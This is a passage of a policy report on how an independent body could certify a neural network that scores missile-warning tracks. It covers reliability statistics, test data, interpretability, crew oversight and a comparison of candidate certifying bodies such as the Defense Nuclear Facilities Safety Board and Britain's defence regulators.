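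The Department of Defense already has a reasonable format for the file a certifier would read. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the department's AI office, proposes that developers make explicit claims about a system and support each one with an argument and evidence. Developers would also plan how to keep the claims true after the system enters service. But the paper calls a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in it. Those stakeholders could easily be the people who bought the system and the people waiting to use it, so a certifier would have to read the file skeptically.

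### Intended use

The file should start with what the network must get right. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have recommended that developers of critical software separate its crucial properties from merely desirable ones and give more prominence to their assumptions about its environment. In this example the developer makes two crucial claims:

- The network causes the warning system to report a nonexistent attack no more than once in 30 years.
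- The network scores no more than 1 percent of real launches below the cut-off.

Someone with political authority should set the real limits before testing starts, because engineers can estimate a risk but have no special standing to decide how much of it the country should accept.

The 30-year claim covers only false tracks convincing or numerous enough to pass for an attack, not those that crews discard every day.

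The developer must also list the conditions under which the claims hold, such as the satellites, regions, seasons, missile types and number of simultaneous launches. A network certified for SBIRS data would need a new certification decision before it could score tracks from satellites in lower orbits.

### Training and test data

The certifier needs to know where each recorded track came from and who labeled it. Wrong labels especially make it hard to count missed launches. If analysts marked a real missile's track as "not a missile" because nobody confirmed a launch, a network that rejects the track is scored as correct.

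The developer must also keep the training and test data apart. Two satellites may record the same launch, and if one recording is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network is being tested on a launch it was trained on. A certifier could prevent this by keeping its own collection of launches that the developer has never seen. But real launches are scarce. The Space Force's figures imply five or six a month, so setting aside 300 would take about four and a half years, and the developer could not use any of them for training.

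Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. In missile warning, the most important data don't exist, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose false reports of an attack occur independently, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/T. After T years without a false report, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T. To support a claim of at most one false report in 30 years, this bound must be no more than 1/30 per year, which takes about 90 years without a false report.

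The calculation for missed launches is similar. If the network misses each launch with probability p, the chance that it detects all of n launches is (1 − p)^n. If it does detect them all, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. Showing that p is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 launches without a miss. One failure during the test raises the 3 in both formulas to about 4.7.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Evidence needed with no failures | Evidence needed with one failure |
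|---|---|---|
| At most one false report in 5 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| At most one false report in 30 years | 90 years | 142 years |
| At most 5 percent of launches missed | 60 launches | 95 launches |
| At most 1 percent of launches missed | 300 launches | 470 launches |
| At most 0.1 percent of launches missed | 3,000 launches | 4,700 launches |

Computer scientists have known about this difficulty for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

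The 30-year claim is thousands of times less demanding, and Butler and Finelli would class it as only "moderate reliability". Ordinary testing still can't establish it, partly because the United States has only one warning system, while an aircraft maker can collect experience from many airplanes at once. Running extra copies of the network on the same tracks would not expose it to new conditions, such as different sunlit clouds.

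Replaying recordings helps, since a computer can score tracks much faster than they originally arrived. Ninety years of tracks at the current volume would be a manageable seven million or so. But the first SBIRS satellite in geosynchronous orbit went up in 2011, so its recordings cover only about 15 years. If the network processed all of them without causing a false report, the result would support a claim of no more than one false report every five years.

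Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the same point as odds. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of lasting that long again. By their formula, after 15 years without a false report, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years would still be two in three. After 90 such years, it would be one in four. To be more confident, the observer needs good reasons to trust the design before the test begins.

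In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defense ministry's research laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Some engineers, however, cite results like those above as a reason to give up on numbers and simply require good development practices. For the claim about missed launches, measurement looks practical. Three hundred launches is a realistic number, so a certifier should insist on them.

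### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The formulas assume that the launches are independent and that the test resembles real use, and neither assumption is safe. If the 300 launches fall into 30 groups of ten near-identical ones, the evidence is closer to 30 launches than 300, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. The system could also be worse at detecting some types of launch than the overall figure suggests. If only 20 of the 300 missiles came from submarines, the upper bound for submarine launches would be about 15 percent even if the system detected all 20.

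An adversary makes certification harder because it can choose how and when to launch. It might use a new type of engine or launch in weather that hides the plume. Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes in a model's input can produce very different outputs, and that an opponent can craft inputs to deceive the model. Peacetime launches, however many, cannot put a statistical bound on what an intelligent opponent might do. The certifier would need its own specialists to try to make the network fail.

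Simulation can supply cases missing from the recordings, including large attacks, damaged sensors and missiles that nobody has seen in flight. Testers can also insert simulated plumes into real recordings, so that the clouds and sensor noise are real. A failure in a realistic simulation is strong evidence against the network.

Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence than failing one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right, could be trusted. A million simulated years without a false report would put a very low upper bound on the rate of false reports, but only under the conditions simulated. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning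 system reported American missiles that did not exist, an error usually attributed to sunlight on high clouds. A simulator would catch such a problem only if its designers had thought to include it.

Testing alone therefore cannot settle the 30-year claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) says expert judgment will inevitably continue to play an important role in such cases. The certifier has to judge whether the recordings are representative, whether the simulator is realistic, and whether the design deserves trust. This requires access to the raw data, the simulator, the network itself and the engineers who built it. A summary from the program office would leave out the details that judgment depends on.

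### Software that nobody can read

With ordinary software, much of the trust in a design comes from reading the code. The Department of the Air Force makes this a rule for nuclear weapon software in its manual 91-119. Verifiers should evaluate the source code itself, and all code, including automatically generated code, should be "intelligible and easily audited". Documentation may help but cannot be the sole basis of the evaluation. The manual probably doesn't apply to missile warning, but it is the closest thing to a public model for a warning certifier.

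A neural network's weights are hard to audit because an engineer can read all of them and still not know which launches the network will reject. The manual's definition of software includes external parameters and data files that affect how a weapon system operates, so it probably covers weights too.

A network's scoring depends almost entirely on its weights, so reviewing only the code that runs it would defeat the rule's purpose. A developer could still satisfy the rule by arguing that weights are data rather than source code, since the remaining code is often short and readable and a verifier could approve every line of it. It would be more honest to admit that the network does not comply and request a deviation, which the manual allows. The certifier could then decide openly what should replace readable code.

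A certifier could require a simpler model whose rules people can follow, if that model detects missiles nearly as well. It could ask for an analysis of which features of a track drive the score, and check whether they make physical sense. It could also limit the network's role, for example by letting it label tracks but never move them off the main screen. The last option is the most reliable because it does not require anyone to understand the network, though crews would lose some of the network's benefit.

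The manual's final check, a bit-for-bit comparison with a rebuilt copy of the program, is also hard to apply to a network. Rebuilding a network means training it again, and two training runs on the same data often produce slightly different weights unless the developer has controlled every source of randomness. The certifier can easily confirm that the weights in service are the ones it tested, but it is much harder to confirm that they came only from the declared data.

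### When the network fails

Since the certifier cannot rule out failure, the file must show what would happen if the warning network failed, as Constellation's file did for failures at Limerick. The developer should consider at least three cases: the network scores everything as a missile, scores nothing as a missile, or works normally except that it rejects one kind of launch. Crews would notice the first within minutes. They might not notice the second for days, because real launches are infrequent, and the third could go unnoticed until a war.

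A developer may offer a second network as a backup, but this helps less than it seems. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini discuss in their 1993 paper, using programs that separate teams had written for the same task improved reliability somewhat, but much less than if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Two networks trained on the same infrared recordings would probably both have difficulty detecting the same dim plume.

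Radar is a better backup because it works on a different physical principle. Similarly, under the Air Force manual, a component that supplies navigation data may not need independent verification if the weapon system combines at least two sources that use different phenomena, such as inertial sensors and radar. However, the software that combines them would most likely need the manual's strictest check. By the same logic, a certifier of warning systems should apply the strictest checks to any program that handles both infrared and radar data.

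### Why a human check also needs certifying

The program office will probably point out that the network only advises and that trained officers decide whether an attack is real. The officers' review can make the certifier's job much easier. If crews catch at least nine in ten of the network's false reports, the network can make one every three years and together they will still meet the 30-year claim. Supporting a limit of one in three years takes nine years without a false report instead of 90, and the recordings could supply that. By the 3/n formula, 30 crew trials without a mistake would support the nine-in-ten figure.

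The saving depends on evidence about the crews, which somebody has to collect and judge. If the same convincing track can fool both the network and the crew, multiplying their error rates gives far too low an estimate of how often both will be wrong. If crews accepted half of the network's false reports, the warning system would report a nonexistent attack about once every six years.

Crews may well go along with a false warning. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and overlook problems it has not flagged. It contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged the 1983 alarm to be false. Petrov's decision was admirable, but one success is hardly any evidence of how often other officers would make the same choice.

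A recent intelligence failure shows how people can pass on a machine's mistake. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. That September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false.

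*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an episode that one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials checked the underlying intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

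CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Schuler credits the discovery to officials who examined the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits it to a Special Operations Command analyst. A chatbot that answers questions about cargo is also very different from a system that scores infrared tracks.

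The case is still relevant because humans were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the question and issued the report, and others acted on it. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the finding look like conventional intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been careless analysts, but AI made it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. A track with a score of 0.97 on a warning screen could have the same effect.

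People did stop the operation, as supporters of the human check can fairly point out, but they could go back to the original intelligence while the ship was still at sea. A warning crew has only minutes, and if the network has put a real missile on the secondary list, nothing on the main screen prompts the crew to look for it.

Crew trials should therefore use realistic time pressure and include cases where the network reports a false launch or misses a real one with high confidence. The trials will probably overstate how well crews catch these errors, since crews in a trial expect tricks, while crews in service may go years without seeing a serious error. The Space Force could reduce this bias by slipping test cases into ordinary shifts, but it would need to be extremely careful, because simulated data on live screens caused the 1979 false alarm at NORAD.

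### Retraining and expiry

Once the network is in service, its developer will want to retrain it on new launches. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in a 1993 paper that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be than the old one. The only direct way to gain confidence in the correction is to run the program for a long time without a failure.

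If the Space Force retrained the network every year, no version would have more than one year of live experience, and a year without false reports supports an upper bound of only about three false reports a year. The certifier can recover much of the evidence by rerunning the recordings on each new version, but only with recordings that the developer has not used in training. Even a sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who learns whether each version passed can gradually tune later versions to pass.

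The Air Force manual is little help with retrained models. After a minor change to ordinary software, testers trace which sections of the code are different and decide how much to retest. Retraining can change every weight, so there is no small section to isolate. The safest course would be to repeat the whole evaluation after each retraining, following the FAA's rule that each retrained version needs its own safety assurance. A certifier might relax this for very small updates, provided that the program office does not decide which updates are small. Even then, the certifier should test the new version on every track where its answer differs from the old version's.

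Freezing the network avoids these problems, but the evidence eventually goes out of date as sensors age, other countries build new missiles, and crews come to rely on the scores. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of decay in AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and may remember earlier work. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence stays current. Agents weaken all eight, so a program can complete every required test without giving anyone good grounds to predict how the system will behave in the field.

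Richard and colleagues exclude conventional machine learning, so their findings apply to this network only by analogy. A frozen network gives the same track the same score every time, which makes it much easier to test than an agent. But in June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a program to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. If similar agents were used for missile warning, the certifier would face all eight problems.

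Their proposed remedies, which also suit the simpler network, are narrow claims, monitoring after deployment, and evidence with a named owner and defined expiry conditions. Kapusta and colleagues similarly want developers to revalidate a system periodically or after particular events. The warning network's certificate could lapse on a fixed date, after any retraining, when a new type of satellite starts supplying data, or when intelligence agencies identify a missile unlike those in the test set. The crews would have to keep practicing without the network, because otherwise the Space Force could not safely switch it off when the certificate lapsed.

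## Which bodies could certify secret warning software

Missile warning software has no independent certifier, and none of the offices that already review Pentagon systems could simply take on the role. The operational test office, the inspector general and GAO can criticize a system, but they can't keep it out of service. Congress could give that power to another existing body or create a new one. A good candidate would meet five criteria:

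1. It has the legal power to refuse, so software that it has not approved cannot enter service in the ordinary way.
2. Its budget and reporting line are separate from those of the organizations that build, buy or operate the system.
3. Its staff hold clearances and can examine the code, the model's weights, the raw sensor data and the simulators, not just summaries of them.
4. Its staff understand infrared and radar sensing, statistics, machine learning and the way crews respond to alarms.
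5. Outsiders can learn what it decided, even if only congressional committees see the details.

Legal power and a separate budget would make a body independent, but its certificates would be worth little if its staff could not access the code or did not understand it.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The closest American precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees secret nuclear weapons work from outside the department that does it. For most of the Cold War, the Department of Energy and its predecessors ran the weapons plants and laboratories without independent oversight from elsewhere in the executive branch. The arms race had served to justify both the secrecy and putting production ahead of safety, according to the Library of Congress history *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009). By the late 1980s the arms race was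 slowing, the Chernobyl accident had alarmed the public, and evidence of contamination and aging plants was coming out.

Congress mostly agreed that the weapons plants needed outside oversight, but argued about how much power to give the overseer. Some policymakers feared that a full regulator could cause so much delay and expense that the result would be "unilateral disarmament". In 1988 the House and Senate compromised on a board of experts that would recommend safety measures to the secretary of energy, who would decide whether to adopt them.

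The Board is still hard to ignore. It reviews the designs of new facilities, investigates accidents, holds hearings and issues subpoenas. The secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond to it. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the secretary must publish the final decision and the reasons for it in the Federal Register, send them to several congressional committees, and give the Board a plan for carrying out any recommendations or parts of recommendations the secretary accepts. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, it must also write to the president.

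The secretary must answer the Board even on classified matters, and the Board can set binding reporting requirements under the U.S. Code that cover them. The publication rules exempt classified information, but anyone can still follow many of the arguments between the Board and the department, even about plants that assemble nuclear warheads.

For a long time, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's advice was enough. Its *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) counted 174 specific recommendations in the board's first nine years, none of which the energy secretary had rejected. Offenhauer found the same record through 2009. The Department of Energy later rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium facilities at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

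The 1998 report also contains the fullest official case against giving anyone the power to refuse approval in this field. In 1995 an advisory committee to the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had recommended that either the NRC or a restructured Board regulate the department's nuclear facilities. The NRC voted in 1997 to support outside regulation, with itself as the regulator. The Board objected that licensing would delay work on the nuclear deterrent, that fines would only take money from safety, and that a regulator able to deny a license could overrule the president and Congress on national security. It also objected to the cost. The NRC thought it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year, while the Board had been spending less than $15 million.

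The Board had an interest in the outcome, because O'Leary's preferred plan would have abolished it after about ten years. Much of its argument about delay concerned public hearings, appeals and lawsuits. It cited a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana whose license application failed after several years of proceedings. This part of the argument barely applies to missile warning, because a body that certified classified software would hold no public hearings and Congress could limit lawsuits over its decisions. The Board's concern about overruling the president does apply, and any design for a certifier must address it.

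The Board's current lack of a quorum shows the risk of relying on an advisory body. By law, it has five civilian members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. It needs three members for a quorum. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that another member's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027.

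GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that Congress made such vacancies more likely in 2019 by barring most members from staying on after their terms expired. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2025 that the Board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. That year ended in January 2026, and Lee was still the only member in July. Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight of the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2026), a summary of a November briefing, criticized the White House for failing to nominate enough people.

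The Department of Energy has restricted what the Board can see. In January 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons program, stopped sending the Board's staff regular reports on its Nevada site. When the staff asked for them back, the agency sent copies but blacked out anything it considered outside the Board's jurisdiction. In a memorandum on 10 March, senior department officials asserted that the secretary could decide the limits of that jurisdiction.

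In an April letter to the energy secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that the law entitles it to whatever information it considers necessary. The secretary may deny access to anyone who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information for their work, but may not overrule the Board's judgment of what it needs. The Board also complained that some department officials were citing the Board's lack of a quorum as a reason not to respond.

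By July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) had told Congress that these were the worst access problems in its history. The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. The Board also could not review electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in November.

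The department reasonably points out that the Nevada site also does work outside the Board's remit. But if the department decides which pages are relevant, the Board cannot check those decisions.

An adviser that is denied information can only complain to Congress, but a certifier could withhold approval until the information arrived, which would give the program a strong reason to provide it. Weapons plants keep operating without a full Board, but if new warning software needed a certificate, the Space Force would want the president to fill the certifier's empty seats.

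Congress could extend the Board's authority to missile warning, but the Board would start with one member and the wrong specialists. Its founding law would be more useful to a new certifier than its staff. The Board's engineers know about fires, plutonium and chain reactions. They have some software experience, since the Board issued a recommendation on the quality of safety software in 2002. In December 2025 the Board also set terms for its own use of generative AI, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026), but using a chatbot safely takes different skills from certifying a neural network that scores missile tracks.

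### Britain's defence regulators

Britain gives its defence regulators more power than the American Board has, but keeps them inside the Ministry of Defence. They exist in their present form mainly because of an accident on 2 September 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to show that a system is safe to use. BAE Systems and the ministry's project team wrote it, with the defense technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. QinetiQ's involvement did not help much, because it advised the project rather than deciding whether the aircraft could fly.

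Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, also blamed years of cuts and reorganization that had distracted officials from airworthiness. He concluded that the people under pressure to deliver aircraft should not also regulate them. He recommended a single airworthiness regulator for all three armed services and the ministry's buying organization, reporting directly to one of the ministry's top civil servants. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*), and the new Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010.

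The ministry agreed to the regulator with an "adjustment" that left the offices that release aircraft to service within the armed services that fly them. The aviation authority certifies the design of new types, but the future operator still gives the final approval to fly them. That division would suit missile warning too. Crews should be able to reject software that a certifier has approved, but not to accept software that it has refused.

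The aviation authority is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, along with regulators for ships, explosives, nuclear safety and other fields. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) promises it freedom from undue financial, political or operational pressure. A three-star military officer leads the authority, appoints its regulators and can take concerns directly to the defence secretary. The regulators write and enforce rules and check compliance. Anyone subject to enforcement can appeal, but the authority's head sets up the appeals process.

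Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator covers submarine reactors and nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence is exempt from some of the safety laws that apply to civilian nuclear operators, so the regulator sets its own rules and keeps them close to those of the civilian nuclear regulator. Ministry policy requires results at least as safe as the law would require. An American certifier could use the same approach, adopting civil requirements where they fit and explaining each departure.

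The British regulators are more open than most offices that oversee secret work. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) rates safety assurance as "limited" in five of the eight defense organizations it grades, including the one that buys equipment. It also criticizes the ministry's senior safety committee for taking little visible collective action on the previous year's findings. But in its 2023–24 report, the Authority put the details about nuclear work in an annex marked for limited distribution.

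The authority has the power to refuse, but it is not independent. It is part of the Ministry of Defence, is funded by it, and answers to the minister who is also responsible for buying and operating the equipment. Its remit would also not cover false warnings of attack, because its charter is about health, safety and environmental protection, and a false alarm need not involve an accident.

The British nuclear regulator has formal arrangements with comparable regulators in France and Australia. The head of France's defense nuclear safety authority answers to the minister for industry as well as the defense minister. In principle, this makes it harder for the defense ministry to suppress an unwelcome finding, though both ministers belong to the same government.

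An American secretary of defense could create a similar office without Congress. It would be a large improvement if warning software needed the office's approval and its head outranked the officers in charge of the program. But a later secretary could abolish it just as easily. Even the operational test office, which had a basis in law, lost most of its staff through a two-page memorandum.

### Laboratories, agencies and borrowed staff

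Several other organizations know more about warning software than either the American Board or the British regulators. Most are too close to the program to certify it, but they could do much of the technical work for a certifier.

The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia employ cleared physicists, statisticians and computer scientists. Their directors already assess the condition of American warheads every year, and the law requires the secretaries of defense and energy to pass these assessments to the president unaltered. A warning certifier's findings should have the same protection. But Los Alamos and Sandia build satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions and supply data to the same attack assessment as the infrared satellites. The laboratories also take paid work from the Department of Defense, which they might lose by refusing to certify an important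 program.

Federally funded research centers are nonprofit organizations that work mainly for the government and may see data that it withholds from ordinary contractors. The Aerospace Corporation, MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory all have relevant experience, but that experience also creates conflicts of interest. The Space Force is the Aerospace Corporation's main sponsor and relies on its advice when buying satellites, while Lincoln Laboratory has developed missile-tracking technology. A center could still verify a system it had not worked on, provided that the certifier chose and paid the center.

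The Air Force calls such work on weapon software nuclear safety cross-check analysis. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)* describes how analysts test whether the critical functions work correctly and whether the program does anything its designers did not intend. In a similar analysis of warning software, analysts would look for conditions that make the program drop tracks or send test data to live screens.

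The National Security Agency comes closer to being a certifier because it can refuse to approve equipment that encrypts military secrets. It has staff with security clearances and experts at finding hidden weaknesses in code. But the agency reports to the secretary of defense, and its signals intelligence may contribute to the warnings it would have to judge. It also specializes in protecting messages from interference rather than judging whether a track came from a missile.

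NASA's independent verification facility in West Virginia checks software for spacecraft and has funding separate from the projects it examines. NASA neither buys nor uses the military's warning systems, so the facility has less of a conflict of interest than any defense laboratory. However, it advises NASA's managers and cannot stop a mission by itself. Many of its staff would also need new clearances, and they have little reason to know how an enemy might disguise a launch.

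The military's own airworthiness authorities can withhold permission to fly, so officers are used to being refused by them. But the Air Force's technical airworthiness authority is part of the organization that buys the service's aircraft, much like the arrangement Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to end. Its engineers also know airplanes much better than warning systems.

Staff borrowed from the FAA or NRC would have experience turning down powerful applicants. They would know how to question a company's assumptions, trace a requirement into the code and write down why the evidence was insufficient. But neither agency has much experience with machine learning in its most critical systems, and neither can easily spare its best reviewers. The NRC was revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents while reorganizing itself, according to a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee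 (2026). Borrowed reviewers would also have no more authority than the body that borrowed them.

Lending staff for classified work has a precedent. The federal board that advises on declassifying records may borrow employees from other agencies, who keep their civil service status, and the U.S. Code requires clearances for anyone who works there. A body certifying warning software could borrow staff the same way, but should not take anyone who expects to return to the Space Force.

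### A new board with the power to refuse

Since every existing body either lacks power or answers to someone with a stake in the system, Congress would probably have to create a new one. It could not give the job to GAO, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that officials whom Congress can remove, such as the head of GAO, may not exercise executive power.

The president would therefore appoint the members, with the Senate's consent. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's limit of three members from one party is worth copying, but members should stay in office until they are replaced. Three full-time members might work better than five. GAO notes that past reviews attributed a decline in the nuclear board's effectiveness largely to bad relations among its members, and a smaller board would be easier to keep filled. A single director would decide faster, but a president could dismiss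 one person more easily than a whole board. Congress could forbid dismissal without cause, although Christopher Hanson's removal from the NRC suggests members should not count on such protection.

Congress would fund the board through a separate line in the federal budget, so the Space Force could not cut the money after an unwelcome decision. The board could instead charge fees, as the NRC does to recover much of its budget from the companies it regulates, but its income would then depend on how many programs applied. The budget should let the board hire its own verifiers and build its own collection of test launches.

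The board would decide whether new or substantially changed software could contribute to the national assessment of a missile attack. It would also decide which changes were substantial, because a program office could otherwise describe every retraining as maintenance. The board would have no role in operations. Once a system was in service, the board could withdraw its certificate after notice or let the certificate expire, but it could not switch the system off, order crews to ignore a warning, or take part in a conference with the president.

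This limit partly answers the objection that such a board would interfere with the president's command of the armed forces. A waiver would answer the rest. The president could allow uncertified software into service by signing a written order that gave reasons, lasted no more than, say, six months, and went immediately to the armed services committees. The president could overrule the board's refusal but could not make it issue a certificate, so everyone involved would know that the software was uncertified. A president determined to ignore the board could keep signing waivers, but each one would leave a record of who had approved the software's use.

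The waiver also deals with the most serious kind of delay, which occurs when the old warning software is failing or cannot recognize a missile that an adversary has deployed. Every month spent reviewing the replacement could then increase the chance of missing a launch. Supporters of rapid adoption are right to worry about such cases, and a temporary waiver is better than a rushed certificate. Ordinarily the old software stays in service during the review, so a slow review leaves the country no worse protected than before.

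For other programs, the board could save time by agreeing with the developer at the outset on what evidence it wanted, as the FAA does, and reviewing each part of the file as it became ready. A deadline would be reasonable if missing it counted as a refusal, or at least did not count as approval. Some delay would remain, and an adversary with no outside certifier might introduce new software sooner. That delay is worth accepting for warning systems, because an American false alarm would be no less dangerous if an adversary had faster software.

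Letting a few dozen cleared government employees examine the software would add little risk of a leak, because employees of companies such as SciTec and Northrop Grumman already work on it. Publishing the board's decisions would be riskier. If the board announced that it had refused a system for missing a certain kind of launch, adversaries would learn how to attack.

The board could avoid this by sending its full reasons only to cleared members of Congress and their staff. The public would learn which systems had certificates, when those certificates expired and how many waivers were in force, but not the permitted miss rate or the test data. The board could delay announcing a refusal until the developer had fixed the problem or the software had been in use under a waiver for a fixed period. The public would then know less than it does about the reactor system at Limerick, but much more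 than it does about FORGE.

Outsiders have recently gained access to other closely guarded software on similar terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors that allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

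None of those evaluators can stop a company from releasing a model, so they are not certifiers. But the redactions apply to what they publish, whereas in Nevada the Department of Energy redacted what the overseer could read. The law creating a warning board should let the Department of Defense request cuts to public documents but forbid it to withhold anything from cleared reviewers. Disputes over cuts should go to the board's congressional committees.

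Finding those reviewers could be the hardest practical problem. Few people understand both machine learning and missile sensors, and many of them already work for the companies that the board would examine. Britain's Defence Safety Authority found a shortage of qualified, experienced people in nearly all defense activities, including safety assurance, and called it the most significant and persistent constraint on improvement. A warning board would at least have a much smaller job than the NRC would have had at the nuclear weapons sites. A few dozen permanent specialists might be enough to review a handful of programs if they could also hire laboratories and borrow staff from civil regulators. Trained reviewers would take years to replace, so the board would need to pay salaries closer to industry levels than most agencies can offer.

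Scarcity also makes regulatory capture more likely, in which a regulator gradually starts to serve the organizations it regulates. The FAA deals with many manufacturers and airlines, while a warning board would deal mainly with one military service and a few contractors. Its staff would meet the same people for years, share their secrets, and perhaps hope to work for them later. Outside critics would see too little evidence to notice slipping standards.

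The Department of Energy's changes to its safety rules have raised this concern. In August 2026 its Project Velocity revised 46 operating directives for its laboratories and plants and canceled four others. The department describes the project as modernization that holds contractors accountable for results. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general in a November letter whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new language. There is no public answer yet, but the same question would arise at any certifier that got most of its technical knowledge from contractors.

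The board could reduce the danger by writing its own requirements, keeping its test launches away from developers, and barring its reviewers, for three years after they leave, from working on any system they had judged, much as the Air Force does for its software verifiers. GAO should also audit the board regularly, with access to its classified files. These rules would not stop a sympathetic president from appointing friendly members, so the Senate would have to prevent that.

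### The candidates compared

The table scores each existing body on how it works in its present field, except for technical skill, which means skill in missile warning. The scores for the new board assume that Congress gives it the powers described above.

| Candidate | Power to refuse | Separate budget and reporting line | Access to code and data | Skill in missile warning | Result that outsiders can learn | Main conflict or gap |
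|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | No | Yes | Partly: the law grants access, but the Energy Department has restricted it | Low | Yes, except classified details | One member, and no authority over the Department of Defense |
| Regulators on the British model | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Partly | They answer to the same minister as the buyers and users |
| Weapons laboratories | No | Partly | Yes | High | Partly: mainly the president and Congress | They build some of the warning sensors |
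| Federally funded research centers | No | No | Yes | High | Rarely | The military sponsors them and relies on them to help develop systems |
| National Security Agency | Yes, for encryption | No | Yes | Medium | Rarely | It is a defense agency that may supply data for warnings |
| NASA's verification facility | No | Yes | Partly: many staff would need clearances | Medium | Partly | It has no experience of enemy deception |
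| US military airworthiness authorities | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Partly | The Air Force's sits within the organization that buys the aircraft |
| Staff on loan from the FAA or NRC | Only if the host body has it | Depends on the host body | Yes, once cleared | Medium | Depends on the host body | Both agencies are short of reviewers and new to critical machine learning |
| New statutory board | Yes, subject to a presidential waiver | Yes | Yes | Would have to recruit it | Yes, with some details delayed or secret | A president could leave seats empty or appoint allies |

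## What oversight models have been proposed

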